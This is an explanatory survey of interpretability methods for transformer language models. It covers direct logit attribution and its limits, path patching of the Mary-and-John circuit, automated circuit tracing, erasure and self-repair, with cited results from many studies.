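*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* compares direct contributions with other ways of choosing heads. It uses texts of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens that contain one relevant sentence, the needle. Answering the question requires an inference from the needle, so the model can't copy the answer from the text. For each head, the researchers calculate the direct contribution from the needle's tokens and subtract the average contribution from an equally long stretch of the other text. They then ablate the top heads by replacing each head's query with its average, so that the query no longer carries information specific to the prompt.

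In Qwen3 8B, removing the 5 top-ranked heads lowered the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones from 0.401 to 0.321, on a scale from 0 to 1, and removing the top 50 lowered it to 0.000. Removing random heads left it between 0.358 and 0.402, and removing 50 heads chosen by the best existing attention-based method lowered it to 0.292. Across the six models, removing the top 50 lowered the overlap to nearly zero in five and to about 0.1 in the other. The models could still recall facts from training and do arithmetic after the ablation, so the drop wasn't just the result of general damage.

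The dot product explains only part of the ranking's success. Another ranking used attention weights instead of direct contributions but still compared the needle with the rest of the text. This simpler score worked about as well in two models, worse in three and better in one, Gemma 3 27B. Removing 20 heads from that model reduced the overlap to 0.118 when the heads were chosen by attention weight, but only to 0.369 when they were chosen by direct contribution.

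They also tried to rule out the circular explanation that removing any heads with large contributions to the answer would lower its logit. They removed the heads with the most negative scores, which they describe as raising the answer's logit based on other parts of the text, and performance stayed close to normal. But a head can also get a negative score by lowering the answer's logit when it attends to the needle. Removing such a head should help the model, so this control doesn't fully rule out the circular explanation.

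The same study shows that a ranking can identify an important group of heads without matching their individual effects. In Qwen3 8B, only 2 of the top 10 ranked heads were also in the top 10 under activation patching, and in Gemma 3 12B only 3 were. The researchers therefore present the heads as important collectively, not individually.

Choosing heads by direct contribution also works better than choosing them at random when the aim is to steer heads instead of removing them. In Zeng and colleagues' work on conflicting instructions, steering random heads was much less effective and made the model's output collapse about 17 times as often. Steering only the heads that direct logit attribution had left out was even worse. Heads chosen by activation times gradient worked about as well as those chosen by direct logit attribution.

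#### A test without a random control

Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) ablated heads in a classifier that detects prompt injection, text written to make a language model ignore its instructions. Their influence score multiplies a head's direct contribution by weights for the head's share of its layer's output and the layer's share of the residual stream. They compared this score with the direct contribution alone and the head's share alone. For each criterion, they removed the six dominant heads on correctly detected attacks and, separately, the six on correctly accepted benign prompts.

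The table shows how many fewer attacks the classifier detected after each ablation. The test set contained about 10,000 attacks.

| Criterion | Heads chosen on attacks | Heads chosen on benign prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Influence score | 257 | 138 |
| Direct contribution alone | 161 | 273 |
| Head's share alone | 117 | 130 |

Bouger and colleagues' conclusion that the combined score finds the most critical heads holds only for heads chosen on attacks. For heads chosen on benign prompts, selecting by direct contribution alone led to about twice as many missed attacks after removal as selecting by the combined score. Removing those heads also made the classifier correctly accept 47 more benign prompts, even though the selection was meant to find heads that matter for benign verdicts.

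The paper reports no control in which random heads were ablated. Every ablation reduced detections by less than 4%, and ablating six random heads might have reduced them as much. The scores are also approximate, because the calculation ignores normalisation. The classifier is a version of DeBERTa, which normalises the residual stream itself after every attention layer and MLP, so the heads' outputs don't simply add up to the final stream. The experiment shows that the chosen heads have some effect on the classifier, but it is weak evidence for any of the three rankings.

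### Where to cut off the list

A shortlist often ends once the scores reach a set share of a total, such as the 80% of positive contributions that Lieberum and colleagues used for Chinchilla. The total can be the net sum of all contributions, the sum of the positive ones or the sum of all the absolute values. For six components that contribute 6, 5, 4, 3, −4 and −4, the table shows how many a 90% cut-off would keep under each definition.

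| Total | Value | 90% of it | Components kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net | 10 | 9 | 2 |
| Positive only | 18 | 16.2 | 4 |
| Absolute | 26 | 23.4 | 6 |

The difference is far larger in a real model with tens of thousands of components. For the median prediction in Oskin's model, the same scores reached 90% of the net total with 53 components, 90% of the positive total with 11,974 and 90% of the absolute total with 23,971. The negative contributions added up to about twenty times the net and the positive ones to about twenty-one times, so reaching 90% of the positive total requires thousands of components with tiny scores. In the other twelve models, reaching 90% took between 31 and 330 components with the net total and between 3,291 and 210,394 with the absolute total.

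Oskin prefers the net total and regards most of the cancelling contributions as housekeeping. Oskin found that a fixed linear function of the incoming stream accounts for about three quarters of what a typical layer adds, whatever the model is about to predict. But adding up contributions can't by itself show that the top 53 components are the ones that matter. The remaining positive contributions still add up to about twenty times the net, and the sum doesn't determine which positive contributions the negative ones cancel. The removal tests are better evidence that a short list is enough to find components the prediction depends on.

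The net total is also unreliable when it is close to zero, as when a model gives "Mary" and "John" almost equal probability. A few components can then exceed 90% of the total by chance. Oskin's minimum probability of 30% excludes many uncertain predictions, but among those that remain, the more confident ones still needed fewer components.

The exact percentage matters much less if it is a percentage of the net total. Across five of the models that Oskin trained, an 80% cut-off kept about 20–25% fewer components than a 90% cut-off, and a 99% cut-off kept about 16–25% more. The definition of a component has a larger effect. Treating each attention head as one component, instead of counting its 64 channels separately, reduced the list from 53 to 24, because contributions within a head cancel before the ranking. For the same reason, Oskin's counts aren't comparable with the 45 heads and MLPs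 on the Chinchilla shortlist.

### Is the top of the list a circuit?

Removal tests whether components are necessary, but a circuit should also be sufficient. To test sufficiency, Oskin kept a small set of components at the prediction position and zeroed all the others there. The kept components recomputed their outputs from what remained in the residual stream. Other positions ran normally, so attention channels could still bring in information from earlier words.

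Oskin searched for the smallest set of components that still produced the original token. The search succeeded on 115 predictions, and the median set had eight components. When Oskin kept the same number of components from the top of the ranking, the model produced the original token in only 7% of cases, and with random sets of that size it never did. In the twelve outside models, the median set size ranged from 2 to 16 components, and keeping the same number of top-ranked components produced the original token in 1–22% of cases.

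The top-scoring components fail on their own because they depend on components that the test has removed, as MLP M depends on head A in the toy model. Oskin's search is designed to fix this. It starts with the shortest top section of the ranking whose removal changes the prediction. It then finds the component whose contribution has fallen the most, restores the components that supply its input, and repeats this until the model produces the right token. Finally, it drops every unnecessary component from the set.

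Longer lists reproduce the token more often. In GPT-2, keeping all the components needed to reach 90% of the net total, typically 69, reproduced the token in 50% of cases. Extending the list to about 130 components raised this to 64%, while random sets did so in 4%. The ranking therefore finds many of the components that a working circuit needs, but a list that reproduces the token most of the time is much longer than the smallest set that works.

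The comparison with the search also puts the ranking at a disadvantage, because the search can test many sets against the known answer while the ranking is tried only once. Zeroing almost everything also removes the components that support competing tokens, which may allow a very small set to suffice. Oskin excluded the 12% of predictions that the model got right with no components left at that position. The search failed on some of the remaining predictions, and in Qwen2.5 7B it succeeded on only 32 of 60. The reported sizes therefore describe only the predictions on which the search succeeded.

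There is usually no single correct set of components for the ranking to identify. Oskin repeated the search from random components and compared the results with those from the usual start at the top of the ranking. On average, the two resulting sets shared 31% of their combined components, and in a fifth of cases they shared none. Starting from the top of the ranking made the search only slightly more successful, at 89% of predictions compared with 85% from the random start, but the random start took about one and a half times as much work. The random-start search still used the scores when selecting which components to restore.

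van Breda and Acar (2026), in *Explaining the Explainer*, reach a more negative conclusion about direct logit attribution, but they use the name for a different method. They replace one component at a time with its average output, measure the change in the answer's logit and rank the components by that change. This is mean ablation, which measures a total effect. No dot product with the unembedding is involved.

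Their model performs symbolic regression, which means finding an equation that fits a set of numerical data points. An encoder processes the points, and a decoder then writes the equation one symbol at a time. The researchers looked for circuits in the encoder, whose components can affect the output only through the decoder. These components therefore have no direct effect on the logits, so true direct logit attribution could not have ranked them.

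To build a circuit for the sine function, van Breda and Acar replaced every component's output with its average and then restored the components one by one, starting with the one with the largest individual effect. Restoring the first 50 didn't improve performance, and they had to restore almost all the components before the circuit met their standard. When they used outputs from other equations instead of averages, performance improved earlier, but the circuit still needed many components. They describe their choice of cut-off as arbitrary.

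This result shows that measuring each component's total effect doesn't solve the problem of turning a ranked list into a circuit, though it provides no evidence about rankings based on dot products. A restored component may do nothing until the components it depends on are also restored, just as Oskin's top-scoring components failed without the components that supplied their inputs. An evolutionary search that tested whole sets of components found a sine circuit with 57 components, which matched the full model when judged by its three most likely symbols. Across all the functions studied, however, the circuits from this search contained 40–78% of the components, so the ranked list may have had to be so long partly because this model spreads its computation across many components.

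## Which important components does the ranking miss?

Direct logit attribution measures only what a component adds directly to the logits at the last position, with the normalization scale held fixed. The ranking therefore misses components that work at earlier positions, components that affect the logits only through other components, and neurons that act by changing the scale. In the circuit for the Mary-and-John sentences, the ranking misses half of the 26 attention heads.

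### Components with no direct route to the answer

The prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" has 14 tokens, and each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads produces an output at every one of them. Of these 2,016 outputs, only the 144 at the final "to" directly affect the prediction of the next word. The others can affect it only if a head in a later layer carries their information to "to". Running direct logit attribution at an earlier position, such as the second "John", doesn't help because it would score contributions to the word that follows there, "gave", instead of to "Mary".

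The ranking still lists every head, which can be misleading. A head that detects repeated names at the second "John" also produces some output at "to", and its score measures only that output. The score may be tiny even though the model can't do the task without the head.

A component that writes at the last position can also score near zero if it writes in directions that a later component reads but the unembedding doesn't. Head A in the toy model does this, and Chinchilla's L24 H18 mostly does too. A score near zero therefore can't distinguish an idle component from one that others depend on. Attribution patching covers these indirect routes, but only approximately.

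### Neurons that act through the final scale

Some neurons in the last MLP, called entropy neurons, have unusually large output weights but barely change any logit relative to the others. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how they work. GPT-2 small's unembedding maps the 768-dimensional residual stream to 50,257 logits, but about a dozen directions in the stream have almost no effect on those logits. Entropy neurons write almost entirely in these directions. Their output makes the residual stream vector longer, so the final normalisation divides by a larger number, which shrinks the differences between logits and makes the model less confident.

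Suppose such a neuron's output is at right angles to the rest of the stream and 0.46 times as long. Adding it makes the stream 10% longer and reduces a logit difference of 3.56 to about 3.2, even though the neuron's direct contribution to that difference is zero.

To measure this effect, Stolfo's team replaced a neuron's activation with its average and recorded the change in the model's loss, once with the scale free to respond and once with it frozen. The two results were about the same for 100 random neurons but differed substantially for six entropy neurons. In some cases, freezing the scale removed most of the effect. The team found entropy neurons in several model families, including the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

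Entropy neurons explain little about why a model prefers "Mary" to "John", because dividing every logit by the same number doesn't change their order. Missing them matters more in a study of confidence. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that ablating the top three entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium lowered the entropy of the predictions by over 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%.

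Researchers can find candidates from the weights alone. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) takes the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest output weights, then selects the ten whose effects vary least across the vocabulary.

It is also cheap to add the scale's response to the ranking. With RMSNorm, removing an output c from the final stream x changes the logit difference from x·w/σ to

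(x − c)·w / σ′, where σ′² = (x·x − 2x·c + c·c) / d

and d is the number of coordinates. This takes two more dot products per component and no further run of the model. For a neuron in the last MLP, the result is the exact effect of zero ablation because no other component runs afterwards. For earlier components, it still leaves out the responses of later ones. The correction is usually small for a single component in a large model. Lieberum and colleagues found that patching one component of Chinchilla changed the final scale little, but they warn that this may not hold for zero ablation in the last few layers.

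### The circuit for the Mary-and-John sentences

Wang and colleagues divide their 26 heads into seven classes. Layer and head numbers start from zero.

| Class | Heads | Where they act | Role | Place in a logit-difference ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | "to" | attend to "Mary" and copy it | top |
| Negative name movers | L10H7, L11H10 | "to" | attend to "Mary" and lower its logit | bottom |
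| Backup name movers | eight heads in layers 9–11 | "to" | mostly copy names if the name movers are gone | mostly small scores |
| S-inhibition | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | "to" | steer the name movers away from "John" | hidden |
| Duplicate token | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | second "John" | detect the first "John" | hidden |
| Induction | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | second "John" | detect the repetition through the word after the first "John" | hidden |
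| Previous token | L2H2, L4H11 | "went" | record that "John" came just before | hidden |

The circuit works by elimination. The duplicate-token and induction heads detect that "John" appears twice. The S-inhibition heads move this information to the token "to", where it changes the name movers' queries. The name movers then attend to "Mary", the remaining name, and copy it to the output.

A ranking would easily find the name movers. On average, they give 59% of their attention to "Mary", and the more they attend to a name, the further their output points in that name's unembedding direction (a correlation above 0.81). But a researcher who found only these heads would learn that they copy "Mary", not how the model selects that name over "John".

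#### How path patching found the hidden heads

Wang and colleagues started with paths into the logits and worked backwards. They took the replacement outputs from sentences with three unrelated names and averaged the effect on the logit difference over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

When the search patched paths to the logits, it found the name movers and negative name movers. Later MLPs could respond to these patches, so the measured effects are not exactly the direct effects calculated from dot products.

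Next, they looked for what controls the name movers' attention. Since "Mary" comes early in the sentence, the keys there probably contain little about the task, so they patched the name movers' queries at "to". Four heads, called the S-inhibition heads, stood out. Patching all four made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

The S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John", so the researchers patched the values those heads read there and found two duplicate-token heads and two induction heads. Patching the keys revealed three more heads with less clear attention patterns, and patching the queries revealed nothing significant. Patching the induction heads' keys at "went" then revealed the two previous-token heads. In Zhang and Wang's comparison, attribution patching badly underestimated the effect of one of these, L4H11.

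The heads that the ranking misses have large effects. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads with outputs from sentences in which the two names had swapped roles. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model preferred the wrong name about as strongly as it had preferred the right one.

Further patches showed that these heads send two signals, one for the name to avoid and a stronger one for its position. Inverting only the position signal gave −0.99, while inverting only the name signal gave 1.77. The position seems to be relative, since adding words at the start of the sentence made no difference. No choice of target token would bring the position signal to the top of the ranking, because a position is not a word in the vocabulary.

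### Heads that push against the answer

Unlike the hidden heads, the negative name movers have large scores, but the scores are negative, so a shortlist of positive contributors leaves them out. Like name movers, they attend to a name, but they lower its logit instead of raising it. Wang and colleagues speculate that they hedge against confident mistakes. They help determine the model's answer, and an account without them predicts too large a logit difference.

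A test of sufficiency may not reveal that a circuit is missing important components. Wang and colleagues built a smaller circuit of 13 heads that left out the negative and backup heads, and it reproduced the model's logit difference about as well as the full circuit did. But when they removed the same heads from the small circuit and from the whole model, the whole model did much better. The missing backup heads probably explain much of that gap, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of leaving out the negative heads.

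A negative score can have more than one cause. L10H7 lowers the logit of "Mary", while L11H2, a backup head, attends more to "John" and raises the logit of "John". Both reduce the logit difference. Scoring the two names separately, with the vocabulary average subtracted, distinguishes the two heads with little extra computation. Keeping both ends of the ranking is better than keeping only the top, but it still misses heads with scores near zero.

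### Working backwards from a shortlist

Path patching finds the heads that the ranking misses, using one or more runs for each sender. Dot products can do much of the same search on the original forward pass, by scoring earlier components against the direction a shortlisted head reads instead of the unembedding direction.

Before the softmax, a name mover with query q at "to" prefers "Mary" to the first "John" by

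q·(k_Mary − k_John) / √m

where k_Mary and k_John are the keys at the two names and m is the number of coordinates in the query. The query is a linear function of the residual stream at "to" once we freeze the scale of the normalisation before the head. Call that scale ρ. A component that wrote c at "to" therefore contributes

(cW_Q)·(k_Mary − k_John) / (ρ√m)

where W_Q is the query matrix with the gain included. An S-inhibition head should score highly here. The subtraction serves the same purpose as in a logit difference, since adding a constant to every attention score leaves the attention weights unchanged.

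The keys and values work in the same way:

- For the keys, hold the query fixed and score what components wrote at the attended position, using (cW_K)·q / (ρ√m).
- For the values, hold the attention weight α fixed and pass the output through the value and output matrices to the logits, which gives α(cW_V W_O)·w / (ρσ).

In the formula for values, w is the unembedding direction and σ is the final scale, as before. A neuron is simpler because it reads one fixed direction, given by its input weights. In the toy model, MLP M reads the second coordinate, so head A gets the highest possible score against it, 3, even though A's direct contribution is 0.

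To find what supplies an S-inhibition head's values, a researcher can then pass the name mover's query direction back through the S-inhibition head's output and value matrices and score what earlier components wrote at the second "John".

#### Where the nonlinear parts break it

Each set of scores adds up exactly to an attention score or a neuron's input, apart from biases. Converting these scores into effects on the answer is difficult.

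Suppose a name mover head attends only to the two names, and two earlier heads each raise its attention score for "Mary" by 2 relative to the other name. Its attention weight on "Mary" is then 0.98. Removing either earlier head lowers the weight to 0.88, but removing both lowers it to 0.50, a drop almost five times as large. The score of 2 is correct for each head, but the effect of removing one depends on whether the other is still present.

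MLPs have the same problem. Suppose two heads had each written half of A's 3 in the toy model. Splitting M's output equally would credit each head with 1, but removing either one would lower M's output by 1.5, and removing both would lower it by 2.

An attention score is also a product of a query and a key, so the query-side contributions and the key-side contributions each add up to the whole score. Including both counts the score twice, so tracing credit through both requires a rule for dividing it between them.

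Shares of credit can also become huge when contributions cancel. If two components contribute 10 and −9 to a total of 1, dividing one unit of credit in proportion gives them 10 and −9 units. Repeating this over several layers soon produces meaningless numbers. Chen and colleagues, whose method traces credit from the logit to the input words, limit the problem by using a larger divisor when contributions nearly cancel. In this example, the divisor would be 15.2 instead of 1, which reduces the shares to 0.66 and −0.59 but loses most of the credit. Without the larger divisor, their scores for input words did little better than chance on a test with 15 prompts.

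### Does it find the hidden heads?

Chen and colleagues tested the approach on the Mary-and-John circuit. They started from heads in the known circuit, ranked the earlier heads that feed one of those heads' inputs, and recorded the rank of the highest-ranked head in the expected class. The table gives median ranks over 100 prompts.

| Input | Expected class | Rank without layer 0 | Rank with layer 0 |
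|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers' queries | S-inhibition | 1 | 3 |
| S-inhibition heads' values | Duplicate token | 1 | 1 |
| S-inhibition heads' values | Induction | 2 | 5 |
| Induction heads' keys | Previous token | 3 | 7 |

In each case, the expected class appeared in at least 95% of the searches. As expected, the S-inhibition heads also ranked first for the name movers' queries but only tenth for their keys. So even without patching, dot products recover the links that a ranking by direct contribution can't show.

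But the test is easier than a real search because the researchers already knew where to start and which input to examine. When they combined the credit from queries, keys and values, the S-inhibition heads fell to fourth place among the components that feed the name movers, and to fifteenth when they included layer 0.

Comparing each head's credit on the original sentences with its credit on sentences that have three different names helps filter out the layer-0 heads, whose credit stays high on any prompt. The filter keeps L3H0, a duplicate-token head, because its share of the credit going into the S-inhibition heads fell from 4.4% to 0.2% on the three-name sentences. But the filter can also remove real members of the circuit, such as L0H1, another duplicate-token head, whose share rose from 10.8% to 14.7% when no name was repeated.

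Results were similar for a second known circuit in GPT-2 small, which completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Chen and colleagues checked four groups of connections that earlier researchers had found by path patching. The best-placed member of each group ranked in the top four without layer 0, but usually around tenth with it. Chen and colleagues had no suitable contrasting prompt to separate task-specific credit from the rest.

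### Automated versions

Several methods carry out the whole backward search automatically. They differ mainly in what they hold fixed.

#### Information flow routes

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, start from the final residual stream at the last position. They split it into the vectors that were added to make it, keep the important ones, and repeat the process at each position those vectors came from. A vector z is important to a sum y if it is close to it:

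proximity = max(‖y‖₁ − ‖z − y‖₁, 0)

Here ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. The method holds attention weights and normalisation scales fixed and treats each MLP as a single step.

The search solves the position problem because it follows attention back to earlier words. It also finds most of the heads in the Mary-and-John circuit. But its proximity score doesn't use the answer token or a later head's queries. An S-inhibition head scores highly if its output makes up a large part of the residual stream at "to", whether or not a name mover reads that output. A vector that points against the sum scores zero, so the method also misses components that oppose the others.

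The routes also include heads that are active on any prompt, though most of these drop out when Ferrando and Voita subtract the results for sentences with three names. *The Same But Different* (2024) applied information flow routes and path patching to multilingual models. It likewise reports that information flow routes find larger and more generic circuits than path patching but need no matched prompts. Finding the routes takes 5 seconds for 50 examples, compared with 8 minutes for ACDC.

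#### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) deal with the nonlinearity of MLPs by replacing them with a cross-layer transcoder, a second network trained to reproduce the MLPs' outputs. The transcoder is built from features, which are learned units of which only a few are active at a time. On a given prompt, the researchers hold the attention weights and normalisation scales fixed and add correction terms for whatever the features fail to reproduce. The input to each feature is then an exact sum of contributions from earlier features, words and corrections. The resulting graph connects the prompt to the answer through many intermediate steps.

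These graphs give direct evidence that tracing backwards is worthwhile. A feature's influence along all paths predicted the effect of ablating it significantly better than its direct connection to the logit did. For pairs of features, the rank correlation between influence and the effect of ablation was 0.72. However, the features only approximate the original model. When Ameisen's team perturbed both the model and this approximation, the effects agreed fairly well in the next layer but increasingly diverged in the layers after that.

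Freezing attention leaves a serious gap in the graph. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph traces the answer to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended there. In the Mary-and-John circuit, the same restriction would remove the link from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers' queries, which determines which name the model outputs.

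*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) fills much of this gap by splitting attention scores into pairs of features, one query-side and one key-side. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the researchers found that heads attend to option B partly because a "correct answer" feature is active there. Moving that feature to other options changed the model's answer. The pairs add up to the attention score before the softmax, so they don't fully explain why a head attends more to one position than another. To keep track of which heads carry each connection, the researchers had to use features of the residual stream instead of transcoder features, which makes the steps through MLPs nonlinear again.

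#### Layer-wise target propagation

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) sends the unembedding direction backwards through the whole model, producing a new direction at each layer and position. This direction represents everything later components would do with an output written there. A component's score is the dot product of its output with that direction. This takes one forward and one backward pass, about the same as activation times gradient, and needs no contrasting prompt.

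The backward pass holds normalisation scales and recorded activations fixed and replaces the softmax and the MLPs' gates with linear approximations. For attention, half the weight goes to the values and a quarter each to the queries and keys. These weights are a compromise, because scores for input words were most accurate with 50–70% of the weight on the paths that carry content, such as the values, while scores for components were best with about 20%.

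The table compares what the automated methods can trace.

| Method | How it treats MLPs | Traces queries and keys | Signed scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information flow routes | as single steps | no | no |
| Chen and colleagues' method | fixed neuron activations | yes | yes |
| Attribution graphs | replaced by learned features | only with Kamath and colleagues' addition | yes |
| Layer-wise target propagation | linear approximation | yes | yes |

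On the Mary-and-John sentences in Llama 3.1 8B, 14 of the top 20 heads under target propagation were also in the top 20 under exact activation patching. The rank correlation between the two methods was 0.905 among heads with a clear causal effect, but 0.39 over all 1,024 heads. Jantsch and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the roughly 900 heads that have almost no effect.

They also ranked heads and neurons together, and measured how the right answer's probability changed as they removed or restored the top-ranked ones. Target propagation clearly beat attribution patching on factual prompts (123.5 against 81.4, higher is better), but only narrowly on the Mary-and-John sentences (86.9 against 84.4). Information flow routes scored 34.4 and 29.1, respectively.

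When only the top-ranked components were restored, the probability of the correct name rose above 140% of its normal value, then fell as the components that lower it were restored too. Jantsch and colleagues say their method misses suppressive heads like the negative name movers because it scores a single logit. That would explain why it misses heads that lower a competing word's logit, but the negative name movers lower the logit of the correct name, "Mary", so they should get negative scores and appear at the bottom of the list.

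## Why can a high-scoring component matter little when removed?

Some components have a large direct contribution, but ablating them has almost no effect. If both measures use the same baseline, the difference must come from later components or the final normalisation responding to the ablation. Sometimes the score exaggerates what the component adds to the answer, and sometimes it is accurate but ablation hides the contribution.

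### Two ways to get the same result

McGrath and colleagues illustrate the difference with two toy functions. The prompt sets a number u, and a component writes x = u. The model's output is y = x + f, where f is what later components add:

- erasure: f = −x
- self-repair: f = 0 if x = u, and f = u otherwise

The table shows what happens when u is 2.

| | x | f | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure, intact model | 2 | −2 | 0 |
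| Erasure, x set to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-repair, intact model | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Self-repair, x set to zero | 0 | 2 | 2 |

In both cases the component's direct contribution is 2, and ablating it leaves the output unchanged. With erasure, the score is misleading because later components already cancel the 2 in the intact model. With self-repair, the ablation result is misleading because the component supplies the whole output in the intact model, and later components replace its contribution only after it is removed.

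A full list of scores would distinguish these two toy models without any ablation, because the eraser has a score of −2. In a real model, many components have negative scores for unrelated reasons, so a negative score alone doesn't identify an eraser.

### Erasure in a four-layer model

Janiak and colleagues looked for erasure in GELU-4L, a small research model with four layers. To measure how much of a component's output b remains in the residual stream a, they used the projection ratio:

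(a·b) / (b·b)

A ratio of 1 means the stream still contains the full amount of b, and a ratio of 0 means nothing is left in that direction.

For head 2 in layer 0 (L0H2), the ratio was about 1 from the head's output to the end of layer 1, then fell to 0.12 after the attention heads in layer 2. Six of the eight heads in layer 2 consistently wrote in the opposite direction to L0H2, and together they removed about 91% of its output in the median case.

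The layer-2 heads might have been responding to something earlier that also drives L0H2. To check, the researchers subtracted L0H2's output from the stream these heads use to compute their value vectors, but left it in place for everything else. The ratio after layer 2's attention then stayed at 0.91, so most of the erasure depends on the heads reading L0H2's output.

Next, they tested how erasure affects direct logit attribution, using the difference between the logits of the model's two most likely next tokens. L0H2's direct contribution to this difference correlated at −0.70 with the contribution of the six erasing heads. On average, the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of L0H2's apparent contribution. This calculation counted only the part of the erasing heads' output that depended on L0H2. Excluding the rest of their output makes a strong correlation more likely.

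The researchers also constructed four prompts on which L0H2's score is misleading. They picked tokens whose unembedding directions align with the head's output, then wrote prompts that make those tokens likely. One prompt is "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model continues with "bottom". L0H2 has a substantial score for "bottom" over "top", which makes it look as if the head helped produce this answer. But when they replaced the head's input with unrelated text, its score barely changed. The same replacement severely affected the scores of four other high-scoring heads.

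Janiak and colleagues conclude that L0H2 doesn't directly contribute to these predictions. The replacement test alone shows only that the head's score doesn't depend on the prompt. A head whose constant output was never erased would give the same result, and its score would correctly measure a fixed push towards "bottom". The projection ratios show that most of L0H2's push disappears before the output.

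This result comes from one head in one four-layer model, on prompts the researchers chose to produce misleading scores. It proves that the problem can occur, but not that it is common.

### How common is erasure?

Studies of larger models suggest that partial erasure is widespread. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) compared what adjacent layers add to the residual stream in seven model families. In five of them, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer's output tended to point partly opposite to the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. GPT-2 and Phi didn't show this pattern. Doubling a layer's output in the next layer's input made the next layer oppose it more strongly, so the opposition is a response to that output. The researchers suggest that each layer adds candidate features and the next removes the inappropriate ones,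 but they did not test this.

*Closed Gates Leak* (Dam and Gopalakrishnan, 2026) gives a simpler explanation. In most recent models, each MLP neuron has a gate that controls how much of its input it passes on. The usual gate functions are slightly negative, rather than zero, when the gate is closed. Many neurons write roughly in the direction they read, so they subtract a little of that direction when their gates are closed.

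Across ten models with gated MLPs, the next MLP's output opposed an average direction by 15–46% of its size. The next MLP opposed the previous layer's output from a different token even more strongly than what that layer had just written, so it wasn't singling out the latter. When Dam and Gopalakrishnan continued training Qwen2.5 0.5B while gradually removing the negative part of the gate function, the average cosine between adjacent layers rose from −0.18 to 0.02. The same training with an unchanged gate left it at −0.17.

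Neither study measured contributions to the logits, so it isn't clear how much this distorts a ranking. If every MLP shrinks most of its input, direct contributions will tend to overstate early components, whose output passes through more MLPs. Indirect effects can outweigh this bias, as they seem to in Oskin's model, where the scores were too high for late layers instead. The shrinkage also varies by direction, and MLPs strengthen between a fifth and a third of directions, so two components in the same layer can keep very different shares of their original contributions.

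### Self-repair in Chinchilla

McGrath and colleagues found both erasure and self-repair in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they ablated each attention layer and MLP in turn at the last token, replacing its output with outputs from 15 other prompts, and measured the change in the logit of the model's top prediction.

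In most layers and on most prompts, ablation did less damage than the direct contribution suggests. We would expect it to do at least as much, because ablation also disrupts later components that use the missing output.

To find out why, the researchers recalculated each layer's direct contribution after the ablation. In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 made those in layer 20 contribute much more. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when it loses one. Several late MLPs that normally lower the logit of the top prediction also lowered it less after the ablation.

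Around the middle of the network, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Ablating earlier layers shifted more of the compensation to later attention. By layer 23, almost all of the response came from MLPs that erased less of the logit.

Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads in GPT-2 small might result from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. DeepMind trained this version of Chinchilla without dropout, so there must be at least one other cause.

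### Self-repair of single heads

Ablating a whole attention layer is a drastic change, and smaller ones might be easier to predict. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated single heads, using ordinary text from the models' training data instead of factual prompts. They define self-repair as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct contribution

For example, suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

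Researchers have found self-repair in several model families, especially among heads in later layers. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Some heads in Pythia-410M had large direct contributions that bore no clear relation to the effect of removing them. On some tokens, later components compensated by more than the head's original contribution, so removing a helpful head raised the correct token's logit. A researcher therefore can't correct a head's score by multiplying it by an average repair rate.

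Part of the repair came from a small number of MLP neurons that normally lower the correct token's logit. In Llama 7B, the neuron that compensated most for one late head often restored at least a tenth of that head's contribution by itself. The neurons involved differed between prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important for more than 16% of the tokens tested.

### Repair by the final normalisation

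Some repair doesn't involve later components at all, because removing a head's output usually reduces the final scale, which enlarges what remains. Let S be the scale before ablation, S′ the scale afterwards, and ΔDE the change in the head's direct contribution at the original scale. If no other component responds, the logit changes by

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

The first term is the increase in the existing logit, and the second is the loss of the head's contribution, which the new scale also enlarges. If the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. A 2% change in scale can therefore produce the repair of about 0.3 in the example above.

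Rushing and Nanda tested this on a last-layer head in Pythia-160M, using the 2% of tokens to which it contributed most. The scale shrank on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, on 99% with mean ablation, and on all of them with zero ablation.

They estimate that normalisation accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair, but the figure is very rough. They describe it in one place as a share of the repair and in another as a share of the head's direct contribution. They also limited each token's value to between 0 and 100%, which hides negative values and values above 100%. They treat the result as evidence that the effect exists, not as a precise measurement.

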